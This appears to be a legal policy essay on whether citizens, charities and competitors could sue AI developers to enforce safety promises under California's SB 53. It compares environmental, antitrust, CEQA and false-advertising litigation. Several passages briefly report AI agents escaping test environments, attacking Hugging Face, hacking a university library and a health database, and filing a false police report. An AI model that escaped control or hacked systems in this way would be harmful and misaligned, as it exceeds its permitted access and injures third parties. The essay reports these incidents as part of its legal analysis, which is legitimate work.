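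Recent settlements in California give this criticism some support. National Law Review's *A Cottage Industry* (2026), written from the defendants' side, describes how the group LA Waterkeeper settled with Universal Molding, an aluminium manufacturer, for about $325,500. The plaintiff's lawyers received $185,500, LA Waterkeeper received $40,000 to monitor the factory, and $100,000 went to environmental projects. The group and its lawyers thus received about 69% of the money. In other cases, companies paid an independent foundation that also makes grants to groups that sue. The foundation gave nearly $200,000 in one year to the fishing group that files many of California's cases.

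These figures leave out what the factory spent on preventing pollution, which was the purpose of the suit. They also don't show that the fees exceeded the cost of the work. The article's more worrying claim is that many companies settle privately after receiving a notice, before anyone files a case. Officials have 45 days to review a consent judgment, but nobody reviews a confidential agreement. A group could accept money and leave the violation in place, the risk Shavell identified in analyzing settlements.

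Adelman and Reilly-Diakun reply that courts awarded fees to environmental groups in only 17% of cases, and that the chance of fees did little to explain where groups sued. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of their fee data came from suits against the federal government, and settlements with companies usually include fees. Kristi Smith's 2004 study, which they also cite, is a better reply to Greve. She found that small local groups filed 60% of the citizen suits from 1995 to 2000, large groups filed 12%, and a third of the suits were against public bodies.

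Matthew Zinn argued the opposite in *Policing Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* (2002), saying that citizen suits can check agencies that have grown too close to the companies they regulate. *Laidlaw* is a good example. When Friends of the Earth gave notice that it would sue, Laidlaw's lawyer asked the state to sue the company first, then drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee. The state and Laidlaw settled for $100,000 on the last day of the 60-day notice period. The trial judge later estimated that Laidlaw had gained about $1.1 million by violating its permit. He also held that the state had not prosecuted diligently, so the citizens' case went ahead, and it ended in a penalty of $405,800.

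Greve and Zinn could both be right. Fees encourage groups to bring easy cases, and under the Clean Water Act a case is easy when the company's own figures show it broke the law. Such a case may be trivial, but it is unlikely to be baseless. The danger is greater where the law is vague, because the plaintiff can threaten an expensive argument over what the company's duty was.

### Which safety commitments could an outsider check?

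The form of a legal duty affects how often citizens sue to enforce it. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun's search found 784 citizen suits under the Clean Water Act but only 148 under the Clean Air Act. Water permits usually set simple limits that anyone can compare with a plant's reports, whereas air permits combine many overlapping rules, and violations are hard to verify. More information alone does not seem to close the gap. Gardner notes that the number of Clean Air Act suits did not noticeably rise after Congress expanded monitoring under the Act in 1990.

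Safety frameworks contain both kinds of duty. The table covers the main duties under SB 53 and some promises a developer might make in its framework.

| Duty or promise | Can an outsider see a breach? | What would a court have to decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Whether the company published it |
| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | Yes | Whether it appeared on time and covered the required topics |
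| Publish a material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification | Usually, by comparing versions | The dates, and sometimes whether the change was material |
| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it | No, because the reports are confidential | What happened, and when the company discovered it |
| Commission an outside test of any model above a stated threshold | Only if the company publishes enough about its tests | Whether the model crossed the threshold and whether the test took place |
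| Use adequate safeguards | Rarely | Whether experts would consider them good enough |

The duties to publish are the closest to a zinc limit, and a charity would need little more than a web browser to enforce them. Developers are also least likely to break them, since a missing document is embarrassing and easy to supply. After *Steel Company*, a developer could probably block a federal suit over a missing document by publishing it during the notice period, though getting it published would still be useful.

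Incident reports would be nearly as easy to enforce if outsiders could read them. California already requires sewer system operators to report spills to a public database. *Of sewage spills and citizen suits* (Green Nylen and Kiparsky, 2016) discusses this practice alongside the lawsuits. When an AI model escapes its test environment, by contrast, SB 53 keeps the developer's report out of public records. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of an escape could help an attacker. But the state could still publish the company's name and the dates of the incident and the report, which is enough to check whether the company met the deadline.

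The promised cyberattack test is harder to judge. Whether an outside firm tested the model is a question of fact, but the promise applies only above a threshold, and the developer measures whether its own model has reached it. The Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed over a condition like this for GPT-5.3-Codex. Zinc has an agreed unit and a standard laboratory method, but developers still choose many of the measurements for the dangerous abilities of AI models.

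A judge would be least useful in deciding whether safeguards are adequate, because the two sides' experts would disagree and neither could point to an accepted limit. That uncertainty encourages rivals to bring false claims, as in McAfee and colleagues' model, and a charity suing in good faith would have to pay for a long trial.

Officials also set the zinc limit, so a plant cannot remove it when a river group threatens to sue. But an AI developer can rewrite its own framework, so citizen suits would give developers a reason to keep their promises vague unless a legislature or regulator set the minimum content of those frameworks.

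When a decision calls for judgment, a legislature can also require a procedural step that a court can check. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Courts check whether the agency did the study properly but leave the decision to the agency. A similar law for AI could require developers to review their safeguards in writing before each release. Procedural duties like these are easy to sue over, and procedural claims made up almost 40% of the suits in Adelman and Reilly-Diakun's data. But plaintiffs won little more than half as often under the National Environmental Policy Act as under the Clean Air Act or the Endangered Species Act. A developer could also comply by writing a thorough review and then releasing the model regardless of what the review found.

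## How often do competitors misuse rights to sue?

Builders in California have used the state's environmental review law to delay each other's apartment blocks. Similar stories exist in most fields where competitors can sue. They can't show how common misuse is, because a proper count would have to include ordinary suits as well as notorious ones, and would need a test for which suits were misuse. Researchers can usually find out who sued and sometimes judge whether the claim was sound, but they rarely learn why the plaintiff brought it.

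### Antitrust

The best figures are on antitrust. Snyder and Kauper used records of 1,935 private cases filed in five federal courts between 1973 and 1983. Among the cases where the records showed the relationship between the two sides, competitors had filed about a third, dealers 28% and customers 22%.

They then examined 74 cases in which a company accused its competitors of "horizontal" restraints, such as fixing prices. These suits were puzzling because a price-fixing agreement usually helps the competitors outside it. Only four of the 74 concerned that kind of agreement. In half of the cases (37), the plaintiff accused a competitor of shutting it out of the market, for example by tying up suppliers or selling below cost.

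Snyder and Kauper tested those 37 claims by asking whether a few companies dominated the market and whether newcomers would have found it hard to enter. Unless both were true, the defendant could not have raised prices by shutting out one competitor, so the public faced little risk of harm. About five claims passed, based on their judgments of each case. One came from a New York concrete contractor whose competitor had formed a joint venture with one of the area's two main suppliers. One that failed came from a wine merchant that complained it could not get access to shops after the supermarket chain Safeway opened liquor stores. Another came from Diners' Club, which sued to keep a contract with Air Canada after a competitor displaced it. Snyder and Kauper call that suit a clear misuse of the law.

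The test shows that most of these suits would not have helped consumers, but it doesn't show that the plaintiffs knew this. A wine merchant facing Safeway may sincerely believe it is being cheated. Snyder and Kauper also chose a category in which competitors' suits looked suspicious from the start, and they did not assess the 471 suits that competitors brought in other categories. Their result is therefore more likely to overstate misuse than understate it.

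Judges also seem to have doubted the competitors' suits. Courts dismissed 37% of their horizontal suits whose outcome is known, compared with 21% of those from other plaintiffs. Only 9% of the competitors' suits ended in a recorded settlement, compared with 24% of the others. The one large settlement made public was $16.6 million, in a case the camera maker GAF brought against Kodak and others. These plaintiffs do not appear to have made much money by threatening their competitors, although a company that only wanted to burden a rival would not have needed a settlement.

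The Supreme Court limited such suits in *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977). Brunswick had bought several struggling bowling centres, and a local competitor sued for the profits it would have made if they had closed. The Court rejected the claim because the competitor's loss came from increased competition. Since then, private plaintiffs have had to prove "antitrust injury", a loss of the kind that the antitrust laws exist to prevent.

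Snyder and Kauper detected little effect. Competitors' share of the horizontal cases fell from 28% before the decision to 20% after it, a difference small enough to be chance, and their share of all other cases rose from 34% to 39%. A plaintiff could often get around the rule by changing its accusation, for instance by claiming that a merger would lead to predatory pricing. But the comparison was crude, as Snyder and Kauper admit, and the data end in 1983. In 1986, in *Cargill v. Monfort*, the Supreme Court used the rule to stop a meatpacker from blocking a merger between larger competitors, so the rule probably screens out more suits today.

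The rule is still a useful model because it bases the right to sue on the kind of loss the plaintiff suffered, regardless of motive. Under a similar rule for AI, the rival in the opening example could sue over customers it lost because the other developer skipped a promised test, but not over customers who left because the other model was better.

### California's environmental review law

The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), signed in 1970, requires state and local agencies to study a project's environmental effects and reduce them where feasible before approving it. No state agency has the job of enforcing the act, so it depends mainly on private lawsuits.

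A CEQA suit costs little to bring but is expensive to face. The filing fee is a few hundred dollars, and a plaintiff can recover its legal fees if it wins without having to pay the other side's if it loses. A judge who finds a flaw in the environmental study will usually cancel the project's approval until the agency has redone the study. Banks are reluctant to lend while a case is pending. In the earlier formula, c is low and d is high, so misuse by competitors should be easiest to find under CEQA.

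The fullest count of plaintiffs comes from *In the Name of the Environment*, a 2015 Holland & Knight report by Hernandez, Friedman and DeHerrera. The law firm represents builders. The report covers all the CEQA suits filed from 2010 to 2012, nearly 600. Individuals and local associations made up 64% of the plaintiffs, established environmental groups 13%, public agencies 11%, and business groups and competitors 8%. Unions and Native American tribes accounted for 2% each.

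On those figures, businesses brought roughly 15 suits a year in a state of nearly 40 million people. The 8% includes some suits by trade associations that were challenging regulations rather than attacking a rival, but it leaves out companies that sued through someone else. A newly formed group with a name like "Friends of Sustainable Neighborhoods" can file a case without revealing who is behind it. Hernandez and colleagues therefore called more than 100 of the agencies that had been sued and asked who the plaintiffs really were. They heard of unions that had backed suits against Walmart in the name of local groups. They also quote a consulting firm that told clients the courts protect anonymous funding of opposition to a competitor's project.

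The best-documented case of a competitor misusing the right to sue involved student housing near the University of Southern California. According to the Milken Institute, a California research organisation, Conquest Housing filed several CEQA suits against a competitor's project over matters such as the number of parking spaces. The courts dismissed the suits and the project went ahead, but the legal fees and delay had put it at risk. Conquest also filed eight suits against the competitor's other projects in California, and two against its relatives' projects in Washington State. The competitor responded with a federal racketeering suit. After a judge refused to dismiss it, Conquest's owners, who had called themselves the "Al-Qaeda of CEQA", closed the business.

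Unions have used the law as a bargaining tool. Two construction unions each sued over the same solar projects in the desert, reportedly because they were competing for the jobs. Another union challenged a planned rail-car factory in Los Angeles while asking the manufacturer for an easier way to enrol workers. The union got what it wanted, the manufacturer did not build the factory, and the press reported no environmental benefit from the deal.

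Hernandez and colleagues conclude that abuse of CEQA is widespread, but they do not say what share of suits is abusive. They define abuse as suing for a non-environmental purpose, and they include suits by neighbours who object to traffic or noise from a new apartment block. Courts treat traffic and noise as environmental effects, so many of those neighbours were using the law as written.

The Rose Foundation, which supports environmental groups, sponsored a reply in 2016. According to Legal Planet's *Comprehensive New State Survey Shows California Environmental Quality Act Rarely Impedes New Projects* (2017), the reply found that plaintiffs had filed an average of 195 CEQA suits a year since 2002, with no upward trend. It also estimated that fewer than 1% of the projects that went through environmental review ended up in court. A state survey in 2017 also found almost no litigation, and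 the Rose Foundation's *New Empirical Study Shows the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) Helps Communities* (2021) reported that the number of suits was still very low.

The critics count homes instead of projects. In 2020 CEQA suits challenged about 48,000 approved homes, just under half of the state's housing production, according to Holland & Knight's *CEQA Lawsuits Remain a Roadblock to Housing in California* (2023). Both sets of figures could be right, because a few lawsuits against very large projects can affect many homes. A low rate of litigation would likewise do little to reassure an AI developer if the few suits targeted its most important models.

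Neither side is neutral. Ethan Elkind, a climate law expert at Berkeley, called the Holland & Knight studies slanted. The law firm's authors replied in Fox and Hounds Daily (*Rose Reports that CEQA's Perfect As Is*) that two of the law professors behind the Rose report still represented plaintiffs. Elkind also regretted how little research exists on such an important law. The Rose report measured the rate of litigation but not plaintiffs' motives.

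### Plastic bags and the 2025 reforms

California's courts do not bar businesses as a class from suing on the public's behalf. In 2000, a state appeals court refused to hear a landfill company's challenge to a competitor's permits because the company's interest was purely commercial. The court held that a corporation must make a special showing before bringing such a suit. In 2011, the state's highest court rejected that requirement in a case about shopping bags.

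In *Save the Plastic Bag Coalition v. City of Manhattan Beach* (2011), a coalition of bag makers and distributors challenged a city's ban on shops handing out plastic bags. It argued that shoppers would switch to paper bags, which take more energy to make, and that the city should have prepared a full environmental report. The coalition wanted to sell plastic bags, but the Supreme Court of California held that it could sue because the ban directly affected its members' business. The court observed that "truly neutral parties are unlikely to bring citizen suits" and that corporations sometimes understand the public interest better because of their expertise.

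The coalition then lost on the merits. The city had only 217 licensed shops that might use plastic bags, so the justices thought the extra paper bags would make no significant difference. The case shows how a court can deal with a self-interested plaintiff by letting it sue and rejecting a weak argument. But the case took three years, and two lower courts had agreed with the coalition.

The justices added that it would be improper to use CEQA only to burden a competitor, with no real concern for the environment. This limit is hard to enforce because a competent lawyer can find an environmental concern to put in the complaint. CEQA Developments' *Supreme Court Reaffirms Corporate CEQA Standing* (2011) concluded that the ruling had in effect removed a defence against commercially motivated suits.

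The legislature has mostly dealt with the problem by narrowing the law. In 2025 Governor Newsom signed bills that exempt many housing projects from it (Reyes-Velarde 2026, *Prop 45 could speed up building in California*). A business group wanted similar treatment for other "essential" projects, according to Walters (2025), in *Ballot measure would broaden reform of California's key environmental law*. Its ballot measure, Proposition 45, would have set deadlines for reviews and lawsuits. Voters rejected it in November 2026 (Law360, *Calif. Voters Reject Prop. 45 Fast-Tracking CEQA Reviews*).

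An exemption protects a housing project from lawsuits by Conquest Housing, but also from lawsuits by neighbours with sincere and well-founded objections. California chose exemption after its legislators had declined for years to make CEQA plaintiffs disclose who they were. Requiring disclosure might have reduced misuse by competitors with less harm to everyone else.

### Lawyers who sue for fees

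The worst documented abuse of a broad right to sue in California came from lawyers. Until 2004, anyone could sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the general public, even if they had lost nothing themselves. In 2002 and 2003, the Trevor Law Group, a small firm, sued well over a thousand businesses, mainly car repair shops and restaurants. It searched public records for minor violations, used a consumer group it controlled as the plaintiff, and offered to drop each case for a few thousand dollars. Many owners paid because a lawyer would have cost them more. The state's attorney general sued the firm under the same law, and the firm's lawyers gave up their licences.

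Voters responded in November 2004 with Proposition 64, which passed with 59% of the vote. A private plaintiff must now have suffered an actual injury and lost money or property. Public prosecutors can still sue without showing either.

Proposition 64 would have stopped the Trevor Law Group, but it would also have stopped Janet Mangini, who had lost no money. Mangini, a San Francisco lawyer, sued the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds in 1991, saying its cartoon camel encouraged children to smoke. In 1997 the company agreed to withdraw the campaign in California and pay $10 million, mostly for anti-smoking education. A competitor that has lost sales can still sue under the reformed law. The state's highest court softened the rule for organisations in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), holding that a group can meet the test if it had to divert staff time to respond to a practice that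 threatens its mission. A safety charity might use that argument against a developer.

Germany relies on competitors much more heavily and has had a similar problem. Its unfair competition law lets a business send a formal warning letter to a competitor that breaks a rule, such as a duty to display certain information in an online shop. If the complaint is justified, the recipient generally has to pay the sender's lawyer, and it usually signs a promise to pay a penalty if it breaks the rule again. Some senders made a steady income from trivial mistakes on small companies' websites. There are no official statistics on how many letters businesses send, so nobody knows what share were abusive.

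A German law that took effect in December 2020 kept competitors' right to sue but removed much of the financial gain. A competitor can no longer recover the cost of a warning letter about breaches of online information duties, or about data protection breaches if the recipient has fewer than 250 employees. Courts can treat a letter as abusive if, for example, the sender's letters are out of proportion to its own business, and the recipient can then recover its defence costs. These changes reduced g, the plaintiff's private gain, which works well against people who sue for fees. The same approach would do little to deter a rich AI company that wanted to delay a competitor's model, because the benefit of delay is part of d.

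### When competitors are the best plaintiffs

False advertising law is designed to make competitors the main private enforcers. The Lanham Act, the federal statute on trademarks and false advertising, lets businesses, but not consumers, sue over misleading claims about products. A consumer who pays $4 for mislabelled juice has little reason to hire a lawyer and usually can't tell what is in the bottle, whereas a rival juice company can test it in a laboratory.

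In *POM Wonderful v. Coca-Cola* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously let POM, which sells pomegranate juice, sue Coca-Cola over the label of a "pomegranate blueberry" drink that contained 0.3% pomegranate juice and 0.2% blueberry juice. Coca-Cola had argued that federal food regulators had already set the rules for such labels. Justice Kennedy wrote that competitors' awareness of unfair practices may be "far more immediate and accurate" than that of regulators. A jury later decided for Coca-Cola, so a well-informed competitor can still be wrong. Regulators also found that POM had misled customers about the health benefits of its own juice.

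In *Lexmark v. Static Control*, decided the same year, the Court set out who may bring these cases. Lexmark made printers and wanted customers to return their empty toner cartridges. Other companies used Static Control's microchips in refilled cartridges, which they sold for less. Static Control said Lexmark had falsely told those companies that using the chips was illegal. Static Control did not compete directly with Lexmark, and lower courts had disagreed about whether that mattered.

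Justice Scalia, writing for a unanimous Court, set two conditions for suing. The plaintiff must have an interest that the statute protects, which for false advertising means its sales or commercial reputation. The deception must also have directly caused its loss, usually because customers believed a false claim and took their business elsewhere. Static Control met both conditions.

This works because the same lie harms both the rival and the public. If a court stops the false claim, customers get accurate information and the rival gets a fair chance to sell to them. An AI developer would be in much the same position if a competitor advertised a safety test it had never run. The developer could lose customers to the false claim, and it might be able to tell from the published results that something was missing. Nobody seems to have counted how many Lanham Act suits are abusive, so the case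 for letting competitors sue rests on their incentives and a few well-known disputes.

### When a competitor wants stricter rules

A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., was much less willing to let businesses sue in *Hazardous Waste Treatment Council v. EPA* (1988). The council, which represented companies that sold advanced methods of treating hazardous waste, challenged federal rules on burning waste as fuel, arguing that they were too lax. The court refused to hear the claim. Stricter rules would have brought the council's members more business, but Congress had passed the statute to protect health and the environment, not the income of treatment companies. A treatment company would gain from a rule that required its technology even if the rule did nothing for the environment.

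The same court applied this reasoning in 2014, when it turned away a natural gas company that wanted tighter limits on pollution from coal plants. But California's highest court noted in the plastic bag case that it had not adopted this federal doctrine. A rival that sued in a California court over safety rules might therefore overcome an objection that would defeat its suit in federal court in Washington.

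The two approaches can be reconciled, because the plaintiff's loss in *Lexmark* was the harm that Congress wanted to prevent, whereas the waste companies' gain had no fixed connection to cleaner air. The rival in the opening example falls somewhere between them. California passed SB 53 to reduce catastrophic risk, and the rival's loss of customers is not that kind of harm. But the rival wants its competitor to keep an existing promise, while the waste companies wanted the government to impose new duties on others. Because the competitor wrote the promise, it is harder for the rival to tailor it to its own advantage.

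In August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI made a request more like that of the waste companies. It asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for dangerous behaviour during training and testing, and to meet stricter cybersecurity standards. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI had lobbied against the original bill. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller companies. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned the governor that large firms can absorb such costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

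Kimura's objection depends on what the legislature does next, because the heaviest duties in SB 53 apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. He also said the safeguards might be needed, and the attack on Hugging Face is good evidence that they are, whatever OpenAI hopes to gain. Legislators can weigh that evidence and set the terms themselves. A court hearing a competitor's suit has less freedom, because the plaintiff chooses whom to sue, when to sue and what order to request.

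### Why courts seldom find a suit to be a sham

American law has a penalty for suing only to hurt a competitor, but it is very hard to use. The Constitution protects the right to petition the government, which includes going to court, so antitrust law generally can't punish a company for filing a lawsuit. The protection is broad. In one case Snyder and Kauper reviewed, Budget accused larger car rental companies of bribing officials to control airport space, and lost because the court treated the companies' conduct as petitioning.

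There is an exception for "sham" litigation, which the Supreme Court defined in *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993). Film studios had sued a California resort for copyright infringement because it rented videodiscs to guests to watch in their rooms. The resort claimed that the studios had sued only to keep it out of the market. The Court held that a suit is a sham only if it is objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win. A judge may consider the plaintiff's motive only after finding the suit baseless. The studios lost the copyright case, but they had a plausible argument on an unsettled point of law, so their motive did not matter.

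The hypothetical rival that sued because delaying a competitor was worth $50 million to it had a 10% chance of winning. The Court gave no percentage, but probably not every reasonable litigant would consider a claim with those odds hopeless. Vague promises make the defence even weaker. If a framework promises "adequate safeguards", a rival can nearly always reasonably argue that the safeguards fell short. Gonzalez Rogers called Musk's charitable trust claim a toss-up, so it would have been well outside the exception even if he had openly admitted that he wanted to damage OpenAI.

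Courts are somewhat stricter about a long series of suits. In *USS-POSCO v. Contra Costa Building Trades Council* (1994), the federal appeals court for the western states said the test was whether the plaintiff had filed the suits without regard to their merits. Unions had backed 29 actions, apparently to pressure a non-union builder, and had won 15, which the court thought was far too many for a sham. The rule protects defendants from someone who files dozens of hopeless cases, but it doesn't cover a single well-chosen suit, which might be enough to delay an AI model until it is no longer worth releasing.

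The definition is narrow for a good reason. If judges punished plaintiffs for bad motives, a developer could answer every lawsuit with an accusation of bad faith and demand the plaintiff's private messages to prove it. That would burden small nonprofits much more than xAI. But because the definition is so narrow, courts have made few findings of sham litigation, and counting them is almost useless for estimating how often competitors abuse the courts.

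### How common is misuse, and would AI be different?

| Field | What researchers counted | Competitors' share | Evidence of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust, 1973–1983 | 1,935 suits, 37 of which they assessed for harm to competition | About a third | About 32 of the 37 failed the test or lacked enough information |
| CEQA, 2010–2012 | Nearly 600 suits | 8% of plaintiffs, including trade associations | Several clear examples, but no count |
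| California's Unfair Competition Law before 2004 | No representative sample | Unknown | One law firm's suits against more than a thousand businesses |
| German warning letters | No official count | Unknown | Enough complaints to prompt a new law |
| False advertising under the Lanham Act | No count of abusive suits | The main plaintiffs | Unknown |

Only the antitrust study allows even a rough estimate. Snyder and Kauper describe at least three suits among the 37, or 8%, that plainly attacked competition itself. If all of the roughly 32 suits that did not pass their test were misuse, the rate would be 86%. If those rates held for every competitor's suit, and competitors bring a third of private antitrust cases, then misuse by competitors would make up between about 3% and 29% of all private antitrust cases. The true figure is probably not near the top of that range, because the 37 came from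 an unusually suspicious category and many of the plaintiffs may have believed their claims. In CEQA suits, 8% of plaintiffs openly sued as businesses, and some of them had reasonable claims. Counting hidden backers would raise that figure by an unknown amount.

Competitors misuse rights to sue often enough for a legislature to plan for it, but the data don't show that most of their suits are abusive.

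AI differs from most of these markets in ways that could make each abusive suit more rewarding. Only a few companies build the most capable models. If a lawsuit delayed one of them and sent $300 million of its profits to competitors, two competitors sharing that equally would each gain $150 million, while thirty would each gain only $10 million. With thirty, one company would have to pay for a suit that mostly helped the other twenty-nine. A new model may also lead the field for only a few months, so a delay that would be a minor problem for a builder could cost a developer most of a model's value.

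Rich defendants, however, are harder to intimidate. The Trevor Law Group made money because restaurants could not afford to defend themselves, but a large AI developer can pay its lawyers for years. Each developer also has its own framework and has probably broken parts of it, so a company that sues a rival over a missed test can expect the rival to examine the company's record in return. That threat should deter some suits, but it did not deter Musk, whose companies brought new cases against OpenAI after OpenAI filed counterclaims.

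## How would courts and developers respond to suits over safety decisions?

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court, asking the court to stop them from building AI more capable than what they already have. The nonprofits do not compete with any of the developers and are not asking for damages.

The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, was New Jersey's attorney general until January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026). The plaintiffs want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable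 than the best they had on the day the suit was filed. The other would bar the companies from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable AI.

### The "unlawful" and "unfair" tests

The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which treats a practice as "unlawful" if it breaks almost any other law. The test for "unfair" is less settled. Some California courts weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness. Others look for a conflict with a policy in a specific statute, regulation or constitutional provision. A third group asks whether consumers suffered a substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

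The choice of test could decide the case. If the judge weighs harm against usefulness, the nonprofits can argue directly that the chance of a catastrophe outweighs the benefits of better models. If the judge requires a specific policy, the nonprofits need a law that disapproves of building advanced AI, but SB 53 regulates that work without forbidding it. The developers can argue that California's legislature therefore approved of the work. But the California Supreme Court held in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) that legislators do not make an activity lawful merely by failing to ban it.

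Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices the nonprofits challenge. The judge would have to settle a different question for each.

| Practice | What a judge would have to decide |
|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones | How much human direction is enough |
| Developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence | What counts as either, and whether building it is wrongful before anyone uses it |
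| Deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks | How large a risk is too large |
| Deploying systems that hack other people's computers | What the company knew, and whether it took enough care |
| Deploying systems that can escape their developer's control | What evidence of control is enough |

The claim about hacking is the closest to ordinary law, because the nonprofits can point to people and organisations that AI agents have already affected. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs allege that agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to Philadelphia's police and bypassed a paywall around Georgia's vote counts. Still, computer crime laws usually require the offender to act knowingly, so a company does not necessarily break one when its software gets into someone else's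 system. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) reports that the nonprofits accuse the companies of knowingly building dangerous technology, but a company can know that its model might hack someone without knowing that it is about to.

The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, citing past incidents and the potential for future harm, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026). A private person can normally sue over a public nuisance only if it injured them in some special way. The nonprofits may avoid that requirement if the judge treats the nuisance as an unlawful business practice.

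Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance verdict against three companies for promoting lead paint decades earlier. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply the same doctrine to an opioid manufacturer, partly because it thought the legislature should make such policy. Both cases concerned harm that had already occurred, and judges usually require strong proof before blocking a nuisance that hasn't happened yet.

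### How a nonprofit can lose money

Since Proposition 64, private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits have lost nothing from a catastrophe that has not happened, so they claim a smaller loss, saying they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models.

Groups that sue AI developers in California can rely on *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). Aetna, an insurer, had threatened doctors who sent patients to providers outside its network. The association, which represents doctors, said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy and advising its members. California's highest court held that this staff time could count as lost money, because the association paid for it and could have used it for something else. But the group must be responding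 to a threat to a mission it already had, and it cannot count the cost of the lawsuit or of preparing for it.

Those limits matter for groups that exist to campaign about AI. If the Alliance for Secure AI spends its money warning people about AI, a developer can argue that the group is doing its normal work and has lost nothing. Irreplaceable Education Fund has a better argument if it can document cancelled projects. The loss can be small, because the law sets no minimum. A nonprofit could seek a court order against several of the world's most valuable companies over a $10,000 loss, which is 200 hours of staff time at $50 an hour. That is 0.5% of the $2 million in stock a shareholder needs to sue a listed public benefit corporation.

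OpenAI has fought claims under this law before. In a brief republished by HackerNoon, it quoted a 2011 California decision in which the court called standing under the law "substantially narrower than federal standing". It also cited a ruling that the imminent risk of future costs is not a loss of money or property. That is a good argument against a plaintiff who relies on the catastrophe itself, but it is weak if the plaintiff has already spent staff time. California's test for diverted resources is now easier to meet than the federal one. In 2024, the US Supreme Court ruled in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* that an organisation cannot gain standing simply by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions.

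### A back door to enforcing SB 53

The Unfair Competition Law might also let outsiders enforce safety frameworks, although none of the five practices in the November suit breaches one. A developer that ignores its framework violates SB 53, and violating another statute is an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. It usually doesn't matter if the other statute gives private people no right to sue. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers use the Unfair Competition Law to sue over violations of a federal banking law, even though Congress had repealed that law's private right of action.

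The developer would reply that the legislature made the attorney general SB 53's only enforcer. But that restriction applies to the civil penalty, and after *Rose* a plaintiff seeking an injunction seems to have the better argument. No appeals court has decided the question for SB 53.

If the argument succeeds, the charity in the opening example could sue over the missing cyberattack test as long as it had spent staff time on the problem, for instance by advising hospitals that used the untested model. It could ask for an order to run the test, which SB 53 does not let the attorney general seek. The hospital network could sue if it had paid for the model because of the promise. The rival could sue over its lost customers. All three outsiders could therefore sue regardless of their motives.

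A suit over one promise would be far narrower than the one the nonprofits brought in November, which asks the judge to decide whether the developers should be doing this work at all. The judge would have to decide only whether the developer kept its promise.

### Deciding how much risk is too much

By mid-November, no court had ruled on the nonprofits' suit and no defendant had responded in court. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately reply to reporters. If the case is not dismissed, a judge will decide it without a jury.

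The nonprofits build much of their case on what the companies' leaders have said. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that a catastrophic incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to underwrite. These statements make it hard for the companies to call the danger imaginary. But Amodei's figure covers AI's whole future, so a judge cannot use it to work out how dangerous the next model is or how much a freeze would help. Suppose the five companies accounted for four-fifths of that 25% risk, and other developers would recreate half of the risk the freeze removed. The freeze would then reduce the risk by 10 percentage points, to 15%, but a judge who made different guesses could get almost any answer.

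Courts would face a smaller version of the same problem when judging a single safeguard. American courts often assess negligence with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which requires a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the accident it would prevent multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a $2 million test would prevent a one in 10,000 chance of a cyberattack that causes $100 billion in losses. The expected loss is $10 million, so skipping the test would be negligent. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected loss is $1 million, and skipping the test would be reasonable. AI experts would struggle to tell a judge which probability was right.

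A judge would also have to consider who would gain from a freeze. The order would not bind developers outside the case, such as Microsoft or the Chinese companies that the Trump administration worries will overtake American ones. It could also preserve the ranking among the defendants. If the limit applied company by company, Meta could never build a model as good as the best one OpenAI had in November. Someone would also have to measure capability, which is difficult if a new model is better at biology but worse at hacking.

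Florida sued only OpenAI, which responded that safety rules should "apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company". That argument is self-serving but partly right, since a court that stops one developer sends business to its competitors. The nonprofits avoided this problem by suing five companies together. Any one developer would gain much less from a suit against all the leading developers, so a rival would have less reason to fund it secretly.

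### Can courts do this?

In September, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that many lawyers doubt anyone could sue to prevent an AI disaster before it happens. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of safety problems persuasive but treats whether a court can suspend a whole category of technology as a separate question. He also objects that the nonprofits treat incomplete understanding of AI models as if it meant that nobody can control them. People fly even though engineers cannot predict everything an aircraft will do.

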